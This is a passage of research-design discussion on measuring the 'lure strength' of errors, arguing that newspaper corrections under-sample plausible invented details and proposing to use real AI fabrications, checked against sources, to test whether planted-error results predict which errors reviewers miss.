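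A researcher can measure lure strength for a newspaper correction in the usual way, by blanking out the detail and counting how many readers guess the wrong version and how many guess the right one. But people made the corrected errors, and most are contradictions. Someone also had to notice each error before the newspaper could correct it. An invented detail that fits its story perfectly may never be corrected, so a collection of corrections probably contains too few of the errors that the hypothesis is about.

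Real AI fabrications would be better material, but they take more work to collect because someone has to check complete outputs against their sources, including the sentences that look fine. The researcher could then have new guessers read each source, measure the lure strength of every fabrication, and show reviewers the original outputs. These errors won't match in length or severity, so they can't replace the planted ones, but they can show whether the slope from the planted errors predicts which real errors reviewers miss.
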